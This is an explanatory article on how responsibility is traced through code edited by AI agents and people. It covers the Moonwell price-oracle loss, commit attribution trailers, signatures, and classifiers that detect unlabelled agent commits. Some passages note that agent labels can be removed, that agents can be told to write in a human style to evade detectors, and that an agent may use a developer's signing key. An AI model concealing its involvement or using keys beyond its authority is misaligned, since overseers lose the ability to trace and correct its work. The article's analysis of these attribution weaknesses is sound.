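# Assigning responsibility for harms in work products edited by many AI agents and people

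## How one piece of work comes to have many makers

When software or a document causes harm, somebody has to find out who made the part that failed and who should answer for it. For most of the history of software, the makers were people, often colleagues in one firm, and an investigator could ask them. AI agents now write a growing share of new code and many documents. A single file can pass from one company's agent to another's, go through several automatic programs, and be looked over by two or three people before anyone relies on it. A work product is the resulting code or document, together with all the edits that made it. Tracing a harm back through those edits requires software engineering, law and some moral philosophy, which define "responsible" differently.

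### From request to release

In an invented but ordinary case, a hotel chain wants to let guests move bookings to new dates online. A manager types a one-sentence request into a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code with little step-by-step direction. The chain is the deployer because it put the agent to work. The company that supplies the agent is a vendor, and so is the company that supplies the model inside it, if that is a different company. The manager does not specify what should happen to the money a guest has already paid.

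The agent reads the existing booking code, writes more, runs it, corrects it and saves the result as one or more commits. A commit is a recorded set of changes in a version-control history, the record of edits that a program such as Git keeps. Each commit has a name, a date and a short message, which sometimes ends with a trailer, a structured line such as "Co-authored-by:". The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its commits into the shared codebase, usually after review.

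Suppose the hotel chain leaves the first review of its code to another vendor's agent. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, offers one as part of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. GitHub's *Shape Copilot code review around your team* (2026) describes two features then in public preview. Customers can connect the reviewer to their own tools and standards, and complex pull requests go to a model that reasons at greater length. The review therefore depends partly on what the chain has connected and partly on which model GitHub sends the code to. If the reviewer proposes a fix and somebody accepts it, the reviewer becomes one of the code's makers.

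The code then goes through continuous integration (CI) automation, which means programs that test, build, reformat or publish code without a person acting each time. The hotel's tests all pass, because nobody has written one for a moved booking. A formatting program re-indents three hundred lines of the file without changing what any of them does. A person at the chain skims the changes and approves them. Then a build system combines the merged code with libraries that strangers wrote, and publishes the result to the live site.

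The build system may also attach an attestation, a signed statement about how a piece of software was made. The companies involved may keep audit logs, time-ordered records of actions kept for later checking. Commits, attestations and logs together make up the work product's provenance, the record of where it came from and who or what changed it.

The following weekend, every guest who moves a booking pays twice.

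### Four questions inside one

Asking who is responsible for the double charges runs at least four questions together, and they can have four different answers.

One question is who caused the harm. The agent wrote code that took a second payment without refunding the first. The missing test and the manager's silence about refunds were also causes. The formatter edited every line in the file but did not contribute to the harm.

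Blame applies more narrowly, to someone who did worse than they should have and could have done better. An approver who was too lazy to review the change properly deserves some blame. If the approver had ninety pull requests to clear that day, they deserve less, and whoever set that workload deserves more. Philosophers dispute whether a coding agent can deserve any blame, since people usually blame only those who could have understood the reason to act differently.

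Another question is whose role it was to prevent the harm, and this can be answered before anything goes wrong. If the chain has appointed a payments lead to review every change to billing, that person has the duty even in a month when all the changes are harmless. If it has appointed nobody, management is at fault for not assigning the duty.

Last, somebody must repay the guests, who will want their money from the hotel no matter which line of code caused the loss or who wrote it. The law and the hotel's contracts determine whether it can then recover anything from a vendor.

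The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew much the same distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), but his list had capacity, a person's ability to understand and control their own conduct, in place of blame. Much of the arguing after an accident happens because someone answers one of these questions and others think they are answering a different one. "The AI did it" is at best a statement about cause, but people tend to hear it as a statement about blame, and sometimes as a reason nobody should have to pay.

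### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about government, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected two simple solutions. Blaming only the person at the top holds leaders responsible for things they could not have known about and excuses the subordinates who did them. Blaming the whole organisation treats people who objected the same as people who went along. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

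Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). A central example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty code contributed, as did the lack of hardware safety locks, poor testing, and error messages so frequent and cryptic that operators had learned to ignore them. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the ease of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of claiming ownership of its products while disclaiming liability for them. Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate, because a firm can compensate its victims without explaining who did what wrong.

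Coding agents make Thompson's method harder to apply. An agent can contribute a great deal to an outcome, but it is unclear what acting "knowingly and freely" would mean for it. The people involved can therefore all blame a maker that the moral test does not fit. Blame diffusion, the spreading of responsibility over so many makers that each bears little of it, can happen without AI, but it happens more easily when one of the makers cannot be shamed, dismissed or sued.

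### The Moonwell loss

The best-known case so far concerns Moonwell, a lending protocol. It is a set of programs on a blockchain that lets people borrow one cryptocurrency against another without a bank. Holders of Moonwell's token vote on changes to the protocol. The protocol gets the value of each loan's collateral from an oracle, a program that feeds outside data such as prices onto the blockchain. If the value drops too far, anyone may repay some of the borrower's debt and take collateral in exchange. Traders run bots that do this within seconds.

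One of the tokens Moonwell accepted as collateral was cbETH, which represents ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. To price cbETH in dollars, the oracle has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ether, which was roughly $1,960, giving about $2,200. On 15 February 2026 Moonwell switched to an oracle configuration that left out the multiplication, so the oracle reported the ratio itself as the price, $1.12.

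The change had gone through more checks than the hotel's. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to pull request 578, which a core contributor to Moonwell submitted and which credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell*, the fullest account of the case, describes the purpose as routine. The pull request switched on contracts that would let Moonwell keep some of the profit that otherwise goes to whoever acts first on a price update. Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, and people reviewed the code too. There were tests in a separate pull request, and Moonwell had commissioned an audit from the security firm Halborn. Token holders then approved the change with 99.1% of the vote. Each check may have slightly weakened the others, since voters could assume that the reviewers had looked at the prices, and reviewers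 could assume that the tests had covered them.

Claude is the only AI agent listed as a maker in Moonwell's record. Copilot, from another vendor, commented on the code but, as far as anyone has reported, did not change it. Rekt is the only source for the Copilot review; Protos, writing about the same pull request, does not mention it. Neither names the people who reviewed the change. There does not yet seem to be a public record of a harm in work that agents from two vendors had both edited. Such harms may be rare, or reporters may stop looking once they have found one AI in the work's history.

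The new configuration went live at 18:01 UTC. Bots began taking collateral in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain records together. By repaying about a dollar of debt, a bot could take a token worth $2,200. A smaller number of users put down a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Four minutes in, Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, cut the borrowing cap to almost nothing, which stopped new borrowing but did not protect people who already had loans. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period, five days in all, which Moonwell's post-mortem, as quoted by Protos, said "could not be bypassed". Such waiting periods are meant to protect users by giving them time to withdraw before a change takes effect, but this one kept the wrong price in place while the liquidations continued.

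The protocol was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, or loans that nobody was going to repay. According to Rekt, about $1.03 million of it was in cbETH, $479,000 in a tokenised form of ether, and $233,000 in the dollar-pegged coin USDC, with small amounts in eight other assets.

Borrowers' losses are a separate figure. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* reports that Moonwell's team counted about 181 borrowers with net losses of roughly $2.68 million. The team valued the seized cbETH at $2,200 a token and subtracted the debt that the liquidators had repaid. Protos had earlier reported that 1,096 cbETH was seized, which at that price is worth only $2.41 million before any subtraction, so the team's figure presumably includes seizures from the later days. Adding the $2.68 million to the $1.78 million would not give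 the total loss, because a borrower who lost the collateral and never repaid the loan still has the borrowed money.

### Who took the blame and who offered to pay

The security auditor Pashov publicly pointed out Claude's name in the commit and at first attributed the vulnerability to the model. He soon qualified this, writing that the human behind the AI decides and reviews, and possibly a security auditor does too. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he later granted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough.

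The details favour Pashov's later view. Rekt lists the edits credited to Claude: a fix to how the code validates a type of number, a guard against deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and a test that a reported price is greater than zero. The list does not include the faulty price feed, and a price of $1.12 would have passed the last test. The article still concludes that the AI made the error, which its list does not establish. Claude may also have written the bad configuration, but we can't tell from a co-author line on a commit.

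Other sources repeat labels of this sort, though. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, blames AI-generated code in its title, but the explanation underneath calls the AI's involvement a contributing factor and allows that a human developer could have made the same error. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

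Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy argued that it did not matter who wrote the code, because an automated test suite should catch this kind of error, and Moonwell had no test for whether a price was plausible. Ohtamaa also gave Claude the pull request and asked which oracle address was wrong and why. This was an easier task than reviewing the code before release, when no reviewer knew that it contained an error.

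But Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin warned that AI is very good at persuading people that their code is sound. An agent's tidy edits could therefore have made reviewers less careful about the faulty line, whoever wrote it. Nobody has shown that this happened at Moonwell. Protos reported that observers noticed more than 1,000 commits on the contributor's profile in the preceding week. At that pace, it seems unlikely that people carefully reviewed everything.

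Moonwell's other incidents also count against blaming the AI alone. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, lists pricing failures in October and November 2025, which left $1.7 million and $3.7 million of bad debt, and an attack in August 2026 that drained almost $9 million. He connects only the February failure with AI-written code. Dividing the February loss among the missing multiplication, the missing test and the five-day delay requires separate methods.

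There was less argument about payment. Moonwell's team wrote that users had suffered through no fault of their own, and proposed to compensate the borrowers. About $310,000, or some 12 cents on the dollar, would come immediately from the treasury of a sister project that Moonwell was absorbing. The remaining $2.37 million would come from future fees over up to twelve months, and anything unclaimed by then would lapse. These figures appear in a Cryptonomist report produced with the help of AI, but a separate summary on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC gives the same ones. Token holders had to approve the plan, so many of the people deciding whether to pay may have been the ones who had voted in the faulty price. Under the plan, Anthropic, GitHub, Halborn and the contributor would pay nothing. By 11 August 2026 the repayments had reached a third round, with 147 ether distributed, according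 to a Crypto Briefing headline carried by FXEmpire.

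## How a code history names people and agents

Claude's name came up in the Moonwell case because it appeared in a line at the end of a commit message. Attempts to trace a harm through code often begin with such a line because it is attached to the change and anyone who can read the code can read it. Nearly anyone could have written the line in Git, which limits its value as evidence.

### What a commit contains

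A commit points to a snapshot of every file in the project, which Git calls a tree, and to the commit or commits before it. It also holds a message, and a name, email address and time for both the author and the committer. The author is meant to be whoever wrote the change, and the committer whoever entered it into the history. They are often the same person, but they differ when, for example, a maintainer commits a change that somebody else emailed.

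A commit from the invented hotel chain might look like this:

```
commit 7c1f0e9b52ad4c6e8f3b1a90d2e47c58a6b3f014
Author:     Dana Reyes <dana@hotel.example>
AuthorDate: Thu Nov 12 10:41:07 2026 +0000
Commit:     Tom Lindqvist <tom@hotel.example>
CommitDate: Thu Nov 12 16:20:33 2026 +0000

    Let guests move a booking to new dates

    Charge the price of the new dates when the guest confirms.

    Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@vendor.example>
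    Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@hotel.example>
```

Dana Reyes is the manager who asked for the feature, and Tom Lindqvist is a colleague who added it to the shared code. The last two lines are trailers.

The long number at the top is the commit's hash, a kind of fingerprint. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026), which proposes better labels, lists the hash's inputs: the tree, the earlier commits, the author, the committer, the times and the message, including trailers. Changing one letter of Dana's name would change the hash. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so every later hash would change too, and anyone with an older copy of the history could tell that somebody had rewritten it. But the hash can't show whether the name was right in the first place.

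The record may well be wrong. Git takes the name and email address from a settings file on the user's computer and does not check them, so Dana could enter Tom's in a few seconds. She could set the times just as easily. The trailers are plain text, and in Morrison's words a sign-off line is "whatever the committer types". A person could also add a co-author line for an agent they never used, or delete the line for one that wrote everything.

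Even when the names on a commit are accurate, they apply to the whole commit. If Dana rewrote two of the agent's two hundred lines, the record does not show which two. To trace a single line, programmers usually run a Git command called `blame`, which lists the last commit to change each line of a file. At the hotel, `blame` would list the formatting program's commit for all three hundred lines it re-indented. The investigator can tell Git to ignore changes in spacing, but other reformatting is harder to filter out.

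### What a signature proves

A developer can also sign a commit with a private key, a secret number that in principle only they can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit has not changed since it was signed. An ordinary Git signature covers the names and trailers as well as the files. If Dana had signed the hotel's commit, nobody could later change the agent's name without invalidating the signature.

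The check is useful only to someone who knows that the key is Dana's. GitHub and GitLab each keep a directory of keys that users have uploaded. With a newer tool, gitsign, developers log in with an existing account instead of uploading a key, and the tool records each signature in a public log. Anyone checking the signature then relies on the company that runs the login to confirm the developer's identity.

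A valid signature shows only that somebody or something used Dana's key on this commit, not that Dana wrote the code, read it, or was at the computer. A coding agent that runs on Dana's machine may be able to use the key too. Morrison warns that the process that triggers signing may have access to the private key, and recommends moving the key to a separate signing service or a hardware device. That should stop an agent from copying the key, but the agent may still be able to get signatures unless Dana has to confirm each one.

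### Author, co-author or assistant

The "Co-authored-by" trailer comes from GitHub, where two people who programmed together could use it to share credit. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, now add the same line to credit the agent. The author field normally keeps the name of the person running the agent.

Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) explains how this works in Codex. OpenAI's early prototypes inserted the line with a hook, a small script that Git runs before each commit. The version that OpenAI adopted in February 2026 instead uses the prompt to instruct the model to write the line into the commit message. Vaughan reports that modern models follow the instruction reliably, but gives no figures. A team that wants certainty can install its own hook, but the one in Vaughan's example also adds the line to commits that people write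 by hand. Users can include the model's name in the line, but the text is fixed, so it will be wrong when they switch models.

A co-author line makes the work look like a collaboration between two colleagues, led by the person. That may be accurate, but the same line may also appear when the agent wrote everything and the person typed one sentence.

GitHub reverses the roles for Copilot's cloud-based coding agent. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. GitHub does this to make it easier to identify the agent's code and the person who started the task. Each commit also links to the session logs. Listing Copilot as the author is probably closer to how the work got done, but if the code fails, the person who set the task is listed second, after a program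 that cannot be held responsible.

An unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, takes the opposite view from GitHub's. The draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, advises that the author is the person who made the substantive creative choices, even if an AI tool drafted parts of the code. It cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 decision in which a US appeals court held that only a human can be an author under copyright law. Projects may still write "co-authored-by: Claude" to record where the code came from, but not to make a legal claim. The draft also suggests a new trailer, "ai-assisted-by", which would avoid the word "author".

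So for the same request from Dana, the history could list Dana as author and Codex as co-author, Copilot as author and Dana as co-author, or Dana alone with a note about AI assistance. Dana's part in the double charges would be the same each time. The order of the names depends on the vendor's or the project's convention, so it doesn't show how much blame each one deserves.

### Why an agent cannot sign off

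The "Signed-off-by" trailer has a more definite meaning than the other trailers. A contributor who adds it agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that Linux developers adopted in 2004, after the company SCO had claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code. Contributors certify one of three things: that they created at least part of the change and have the right to release it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this; or that they received it from someone who certified the same and have not modified it. They also accept that the record is public.

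In the Linux kernel, each maintainer who passes a change along adds another sign-off, so a commit message can end with a list of the people who handled the change, roughly in order. Most projects don't record this much.

The certificate covers the right to contribute code, not whether the code works. Dana's sign-off would mean that the hotel's project may use the change, but an investigator could not tell from it whether Dana had thought about refunds.

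The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must sign off. The kernel's rules also give that person duties well beyond the certificate's terms, including reviewing everything the AI generated.

This rule also helps explain why the kernel has a separate trailer for AI. In a July 2025 discussion, the developer Steven Rostedt suggested treating AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a human would get credit for the same help. Kees Cook replied that the kernel already had tags for that, including "Co-developed-by". Kernel rules require that tag to be followed by the co-developer's own sign-off. Cook's mock example gave the large language model an email address ending in "legal.standing". An agent that cannot sign off therefore doesn't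 qualify as a co-developer under the kernel's rules, regardless of how much it wrote.

Kernel developers settled on the tag "Assisted-by", which at first had to include the agent's name and the model's version. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, had said that the rules would go in unless someone objected strongly, and according to the message adopting them, nobody did.

### The dispute over naming the model

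On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner, a senior kernel developer, proposed replacing the agent's name and model version with the single word "LLM" (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). He argued that the history had become free advertising for AI companies and that nobody had explained what the detail was for. He would have preferred to drop disclosure completely because, he said, most people outside the core group ignored the rule anyway.

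Corbet replied that he recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits a particular model might have tainted if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether either use would ever prove helpful, and he agreed that a rule everybody ignored was not worth much. Some people were complying. In the first test release of Linux 7.2, 706 commits, about 5% of the total, had the trailer, though nobody knew how many should have had it.

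A rival patch, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), would have gone further by removing the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, opposed this because the trailer was already useful in reviewing patches. Kroah-Hartman did not care what it contained as long as it showed that a patch needed different scrutiny from one a person had written alone. Kroah-Hartman added that some companies refused to let their model's name appear. Theodore Ts'o, in an email that Mauro Carvalho Chehab quoted, made a similar point about developers who use unreleased models.

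Others thought the name mattered less than how much the AI had done. One developer suggested adding a comment to the trailer, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner answered that each part of the kernel could set its own rule if it wanted that detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops tools for kernel maintainers, had already instructed an agent to record in brackets what it was used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

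Three weeks after the proposal, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, posted a tidied version but hesitated to apply it without a clearer consensus. At least one maintainer was stripping the trailer from patches before accepting them, and Corbet asked whether the shorter form would stop this. Several developers approved the change. The rules in linux-next, the tree where developers collect changes for future releases, now give the format as "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by any specialised analysis tools.

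Oddly, a contributor may still name coccinelle, a free program that searches for patterns in code, but has no place to name the model that wrote the patch. This makes little difference to reviewers, who mainly want to know when to look harder, but it makes harms more difficult to trace. A commit that agents from two vendors worked on now has the same label as a commit from one, and the label no longer identifies any vendor. Searching the old labels for one model's work would also have been unreliable, because many contributors left them out, but it would have found some of that work.

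### Copilot's name on other people's code

The kernel's developers were worried mostly about missing labels. Users of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, got false ones.

In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, off by default, that could credit Copilot as co-author when a commit contained AI-generated code. *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) presents the release as making agents practical for longer tasks. Sourav Rudra of the news site It's FOSS reported that a Microsoft product manager submitted a change to the setting's default in April, and that the editor began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to users' commits. Some of those users had written their code without Copilot.

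Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* (2026) took its title from the complaint of a user who had never wanted such trailers and now risked appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved. The trailer was also easy to miss because the editor added it without showing it to the user first. A developer named Vasyura, who appears to work for Microsoft, replied that there had been no ill intent and that many similar tools do the same. Microsoft then turned the setting off by default again. Vasyura said the reason was a bug in the feature, not the backlash.

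Microsoft itself documented little of this episode. Visual Studio Code 1.119 (2026) came out on 6 May with the default set back to off. Its release notes describe rearranged Markdown settings and an easter egg, but do not mention the co-author line. Someone examining a commit from that spring a few years from now would have to know about the episode from another source.

If one of those commits caused a loss, the trailer would point to a vendor whose product had not touched the code, which could help the person who wrote the code avoid blame. The label at Moonwell came from a different tool, and nobody has suggested it was false. But because an editor can add a co-author line by default, an investigator needs to find out which program added the line, and under what settings, before relying on it.

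### How labels go missing

Some people turn the labels off. In Codex, they can do this by leaving a value empty in the settings file, and Claude Code has a similar option. According to Vaughan, company administrators could not lock the Codex setting as of March 2026. An employer may therefore require a label on every agent's work and have no easy way to enforce it.

Labels can also be lost by accident. Many teams use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one. Suppose the hotel's pull request has six commits from the coding agent, one fix from the reviewing agent, and one spelling correction from Dana. If the merging tool does not copy the trailers to the combined commit, the main history no longer names the agents, which Morrison calls a "silent loss of attribution". If it does copy them, the commit names both agents, and a reader can no longer tell which one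 wrote the faulty payment code. The original commits may survive in the pull request or on somebody's laptop, but teams often delete finished branches.

Code that a person pastes from a chat window has no label showing where it came from. Git compares the new files with the old ones, which doesn't show whether somebody typed a line, copied it from a textbook or got it from a chatbot. It records the person who commits the code as the author, unless they add a note.

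An agent running under Dana's account on Dana's computer usually takes Dana's name and email from the Git settings and uploads its commits with Dana's login. If the commits have no trailer naming the agent, the record is identical to one Dana would have made alone. If the agent had its own account, its commits would show a different name even without a trailer.

It is hard to say how often all this happens, because usually nobody knows how much of a project AI wrote. A mathematics project is a rare exception. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn a proof of about a hundred pages into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The theorem is part of a famous result about what someone can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. The work took 63 days and produced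 126,367 lines in 337 files. Agents generated every line under human supervision, and different models and users could take over the work from one another.

Lu and colleagues have published the development history, so anyone can check its labels against a known answer. Any commit that added Lean code without naming an agent is missing a label.

Most projects can't be checked this way. The kernel's 5% is best read as a minimum, because many contributors ignored the rule and at least one maintainer was removing the labels. There is no good way to calculate the true figure from it.

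A missing label is therefore weak evidence that no agent took part, but a label is somewhat better evidence that one did, at least where no editor added it by default.

### A proposal for signed labels

Morrison's proposal is meant to fix part of this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft, and the current version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

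The draft would replace the single co-author line with three trailers. "Acted-By" would name a person or organisation with a signing key. "Executed-By" would name a bot acting for them, with a more limited key. "Drafted-With" would name an AI model, which would have no signing key. A commit could list several models, so readers could see when agents from two vendors had worked on it. Software that checks commits would have to reject any commit that named a model in the "Acted-By" line, so GitHub could not present Copilot as the responsible actor.

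The names are handles beginning with a tilde, such as ~alice. The checking program finds a handle's public key by looking up the handle in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. This is meant to free developers from the separate key directories of GitHub and GitLab. It would also require them to adopt a new naming system, whose records use the label "alter", a word that also appears in the name of Morrison's company, Alter Meridian.

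The checking program would then sort commits into "verified", "claimed" and "anonymous". Morrison acknowledges that a verified commit shows only that whoever held the key signed that particular snapshot of the files. It does not show that the signer wrote or reviewed the code, that any of the listed bots or models took part, or that a bot stayed within the authority its owner had given it. The draft calls its labels "recognition-grade rather than certainty-grade", and forbids software from describing a signed commit in terms that imply supervision or review.

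The draft omits or plays down further weaknesses in the design. The design's signature covers only the tree, so that it will survive when developers reorganise their history. An ordinary Git signature covers the whole commit, so it breaks when they do this. But a tree includes every file in the project. If Tom moves Dana's commit on top of a colleague's unrelated change, the tree changes and Dana's signature no longer matches. This would happen very often on a busy project.

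Because the signature does not cover the commit message, somebody could also delete the "Drafted-With" line, or add a false one, and the commit would still count as verified. Morrison argues that a signature at least makes a false line attributable to a named person, but that is doubtful if someone else could have added the line after signing. An optional entry in a public log is supposed to tie the signature to one commit, but the draft leaves the log's design to a future document. In the meantime, a team could also add an ordinary Git signature, which would protect the trailers until the next squash merge.

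A signature scheme cannot force people to disclose that they used an agent. The draft leaves disclosure to workplace policy and regulation, and says it offers honest committers a way to record agent use truthfully. If Dana left out the "Drafted-With" line and signed the commit, the commit would still pass every check, and someone would have to identify the agent from other evidence.

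## Identifying an agent that left no label

If Dana's commit names no agent, an investigator can still examine its style. Coding agents' work shows characteristic patterns, especially in how they describe it, and a program trained on labelled examples can look for those patterns in unlabelled ones. This works better for some agents than for others, and worst on code written by several agents or people.

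### How a classifier compares habits

A classifier is a program that learns to sort items into categories from examples whose categories are already known. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) built one for pull requests, using examples from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests. Five coding agents (Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor) produced 33,580 of the examples, and AIDev attributes the other 6,618 to people.

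AgenTag uses a pull request's title and description, commit messages, added code, and a few dozen measurements such as the number of files changed and the hour of submission. It converts the text and code into lists of numbers, so that similar passages get similar numbers. Training then adjusts the numbers until pull requests by the same agent are close together and those by different agents are far apart. AgenTag attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

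Some of the habits are easy to spot without a program. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex's commit messages had a median length of 35 characters, compared with 231 for Claude Code, which usually wrote a summary line followed by bullet points.

AgenTag's overall F1 score is 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's attributions that are correct, with recall, the share of an agent's work that the program finds. The 0.96 is an average that gives more weight to agents with more pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of the total. If all five agents count equally, the average is 0.84. Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, scored 0.56.

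The prose was much more useful than the code for identifying the agent. In a test with more even numbers from each agent, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.89, while the added code alone scored 0.59. Adding the code to everything else didn't help. AgenTag read only the first 4,000 characters of added code, so a closer analysis might find more, but Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code and all did poorly. By contrast, earlier research on human programmers found that their code style identifies them best.

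This is awkward for an investigator, because the hotel's guests lost money through the code, not its description. If Dana wrote the code and asked an agent to write the commit message, AgenTag would probably credit the agent. If the agent wrote the code and Dana typed the message "let guests change dates", AgenTag might well miss the agent.

### Removing the labels

A classifier could also get a high score by reading the agent's name. AIDev had found Claude Code's pull requests by their trailers, so a classifier that could see the trailers would only be repeating that search. To prevent this, Ghaleb deleted the trailers before taking any measurements, then the links and template text that vendors' tools insert, and then any remaining mention of a tool's name. The scores above come from this stripped text.

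In a separate test using only the prose, restoring all the labels raised F1 from 0.947 to 0.973. Most agents were nearly as recognisable without the labels, but Claude Code's score rose from 0.45 to 0.72 with them, so it is much harder to identify when a user turns off its trailer.

But someone who wants to hide an agent can disguise its style as well as delete its labels. Ghaleb notes that a user could use a project file to tell the agent to write in a plain, human style. AgenTag has not been tested on agents given such an instruction.

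### Agents the classifier has never seen

So far, every pull request came from one of five agents, and AgenTag had to choose among them. Researchers call this a closed-set task. If somebody at the hotel used a sixth agent, a closed-set classifier would still pick one of the five. Open-set recognition adds the answer "none of these", which AgenTag gives when a pull request differs too much from every known agent's pull requests.

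To test this, Ghaleb left each agent out of the training in turn and measured AUC, which here is the chance that AgenTag rates a random pull request from the missing agent as less familiar than a random one from a known agent. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. AgenTag averaged 0.84, which Ghaleb judges good enough for "triage rather than adjudication". AgenTag can also learn a new agent from ten labelled pull requests, but its average F1 across all five agents is then only 0.67.

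### Attributing single commits

A pull request can contain commits by more than one agent or person, so an investigator would prefer to attribute each commit separately. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether this is possible. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, about 170,000 of them by five agents. Google's Jules replaced Codex, whose commits their rules could not identify. They hid the labels and tried to determine only whether an agent or a person had made each commit. None of the test projects were in the training data, and agents had made 5.9% of the test commits, the share that the researchers actually observed.

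The best detector on the full test weighs the words in the commit message and the code. Its AUC was 0.859, but its precision was 0.332, meaning that about two-thirds of the commits it flagged had no sign of an agent. It found only half of the agents' commits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with sixteen examples in its prompt, did about as well on a smaller sample, so a stronger general-purpose model does not obviously solve the problem.

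Much of the signal was the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the same detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.86 to 0.60. People's commit messages have also grown longer since 2021, which may make this clue less useful.

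The detectors also did badly on agents they weren't trained on. With Claude Code left out of training, the word-based detector reached an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Another detector, which relied mostly on message length and change size, reached 0.70 but caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold.

Accuracy also changed over time. A detector trained on June 2025 commits had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The researchers suggest that Copilot's standard template lines became rarer and then common again. An error rate measured in one year may therefore not apply to a commit from the next.

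### Why one accusation in three can be false

Even a much better detector would lead to many false accusations if people made most of the commits. Suppose the hotel's repository has 1,000 commits, of which 100 are unlabelled agent work and 900 are human. A detector that catches 90% of the agent commits and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would flag 90 agent commits and 45 human ones. One in three of its 135 flags would be wrong.

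The result depends heavily on how common agent work is:

| Agent commits per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

The detector is 18 times as likely to flag an agent commit as a human one (90% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by 18. If those odds start at 1 to 9, a flag raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

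AgenTag scored 0.89 at telling agents from people in a test with equal numbers of each, as in the top row. The best detector in *Agent or Human?* was tested on a mix between those in the lower two rows. Out of 1,000 such commits, it would flag about 88, of which 29 would be by agents and 59 by people, and it would miss another 30 by agents. A flag multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by about eight. The detector's weighted F1 was still 0.92, because most commits were by people and it classified most of those correctly. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a score of 0.92 for a detector whose flags are mostly wrong.

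Some of these apparent false accusations may be correct, since "human" in this data only means that nobody found an agent's label. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI in 5% of the pull requests that AIDev attributes to people. The detectors could therefore be somewhat more accurate than they appear, but nobody knows by how much.

### Code with several makers

Both studies give each item a single label, which is a poor fit for the hotel's code. Horikawa and colleagues excluded the 243 commits that matched more than one agent. Ghaleb kept eleven Cursor pull requests that also had a Claude Code trailer, but counted them as Cursor's. Both studies' accuracy figures are therefore of little use for judging work by agents from two vendors.

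Mixed work is common. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by Horikawa and colleagues, reports that 214 of 475 merged Claude Code pull requests (45.1%), all from early 2025, were revised between submission and merging. Claude co-authored some of the revisions in 41% of those 214, so the 45.1% should not be read as the share that people corrected.

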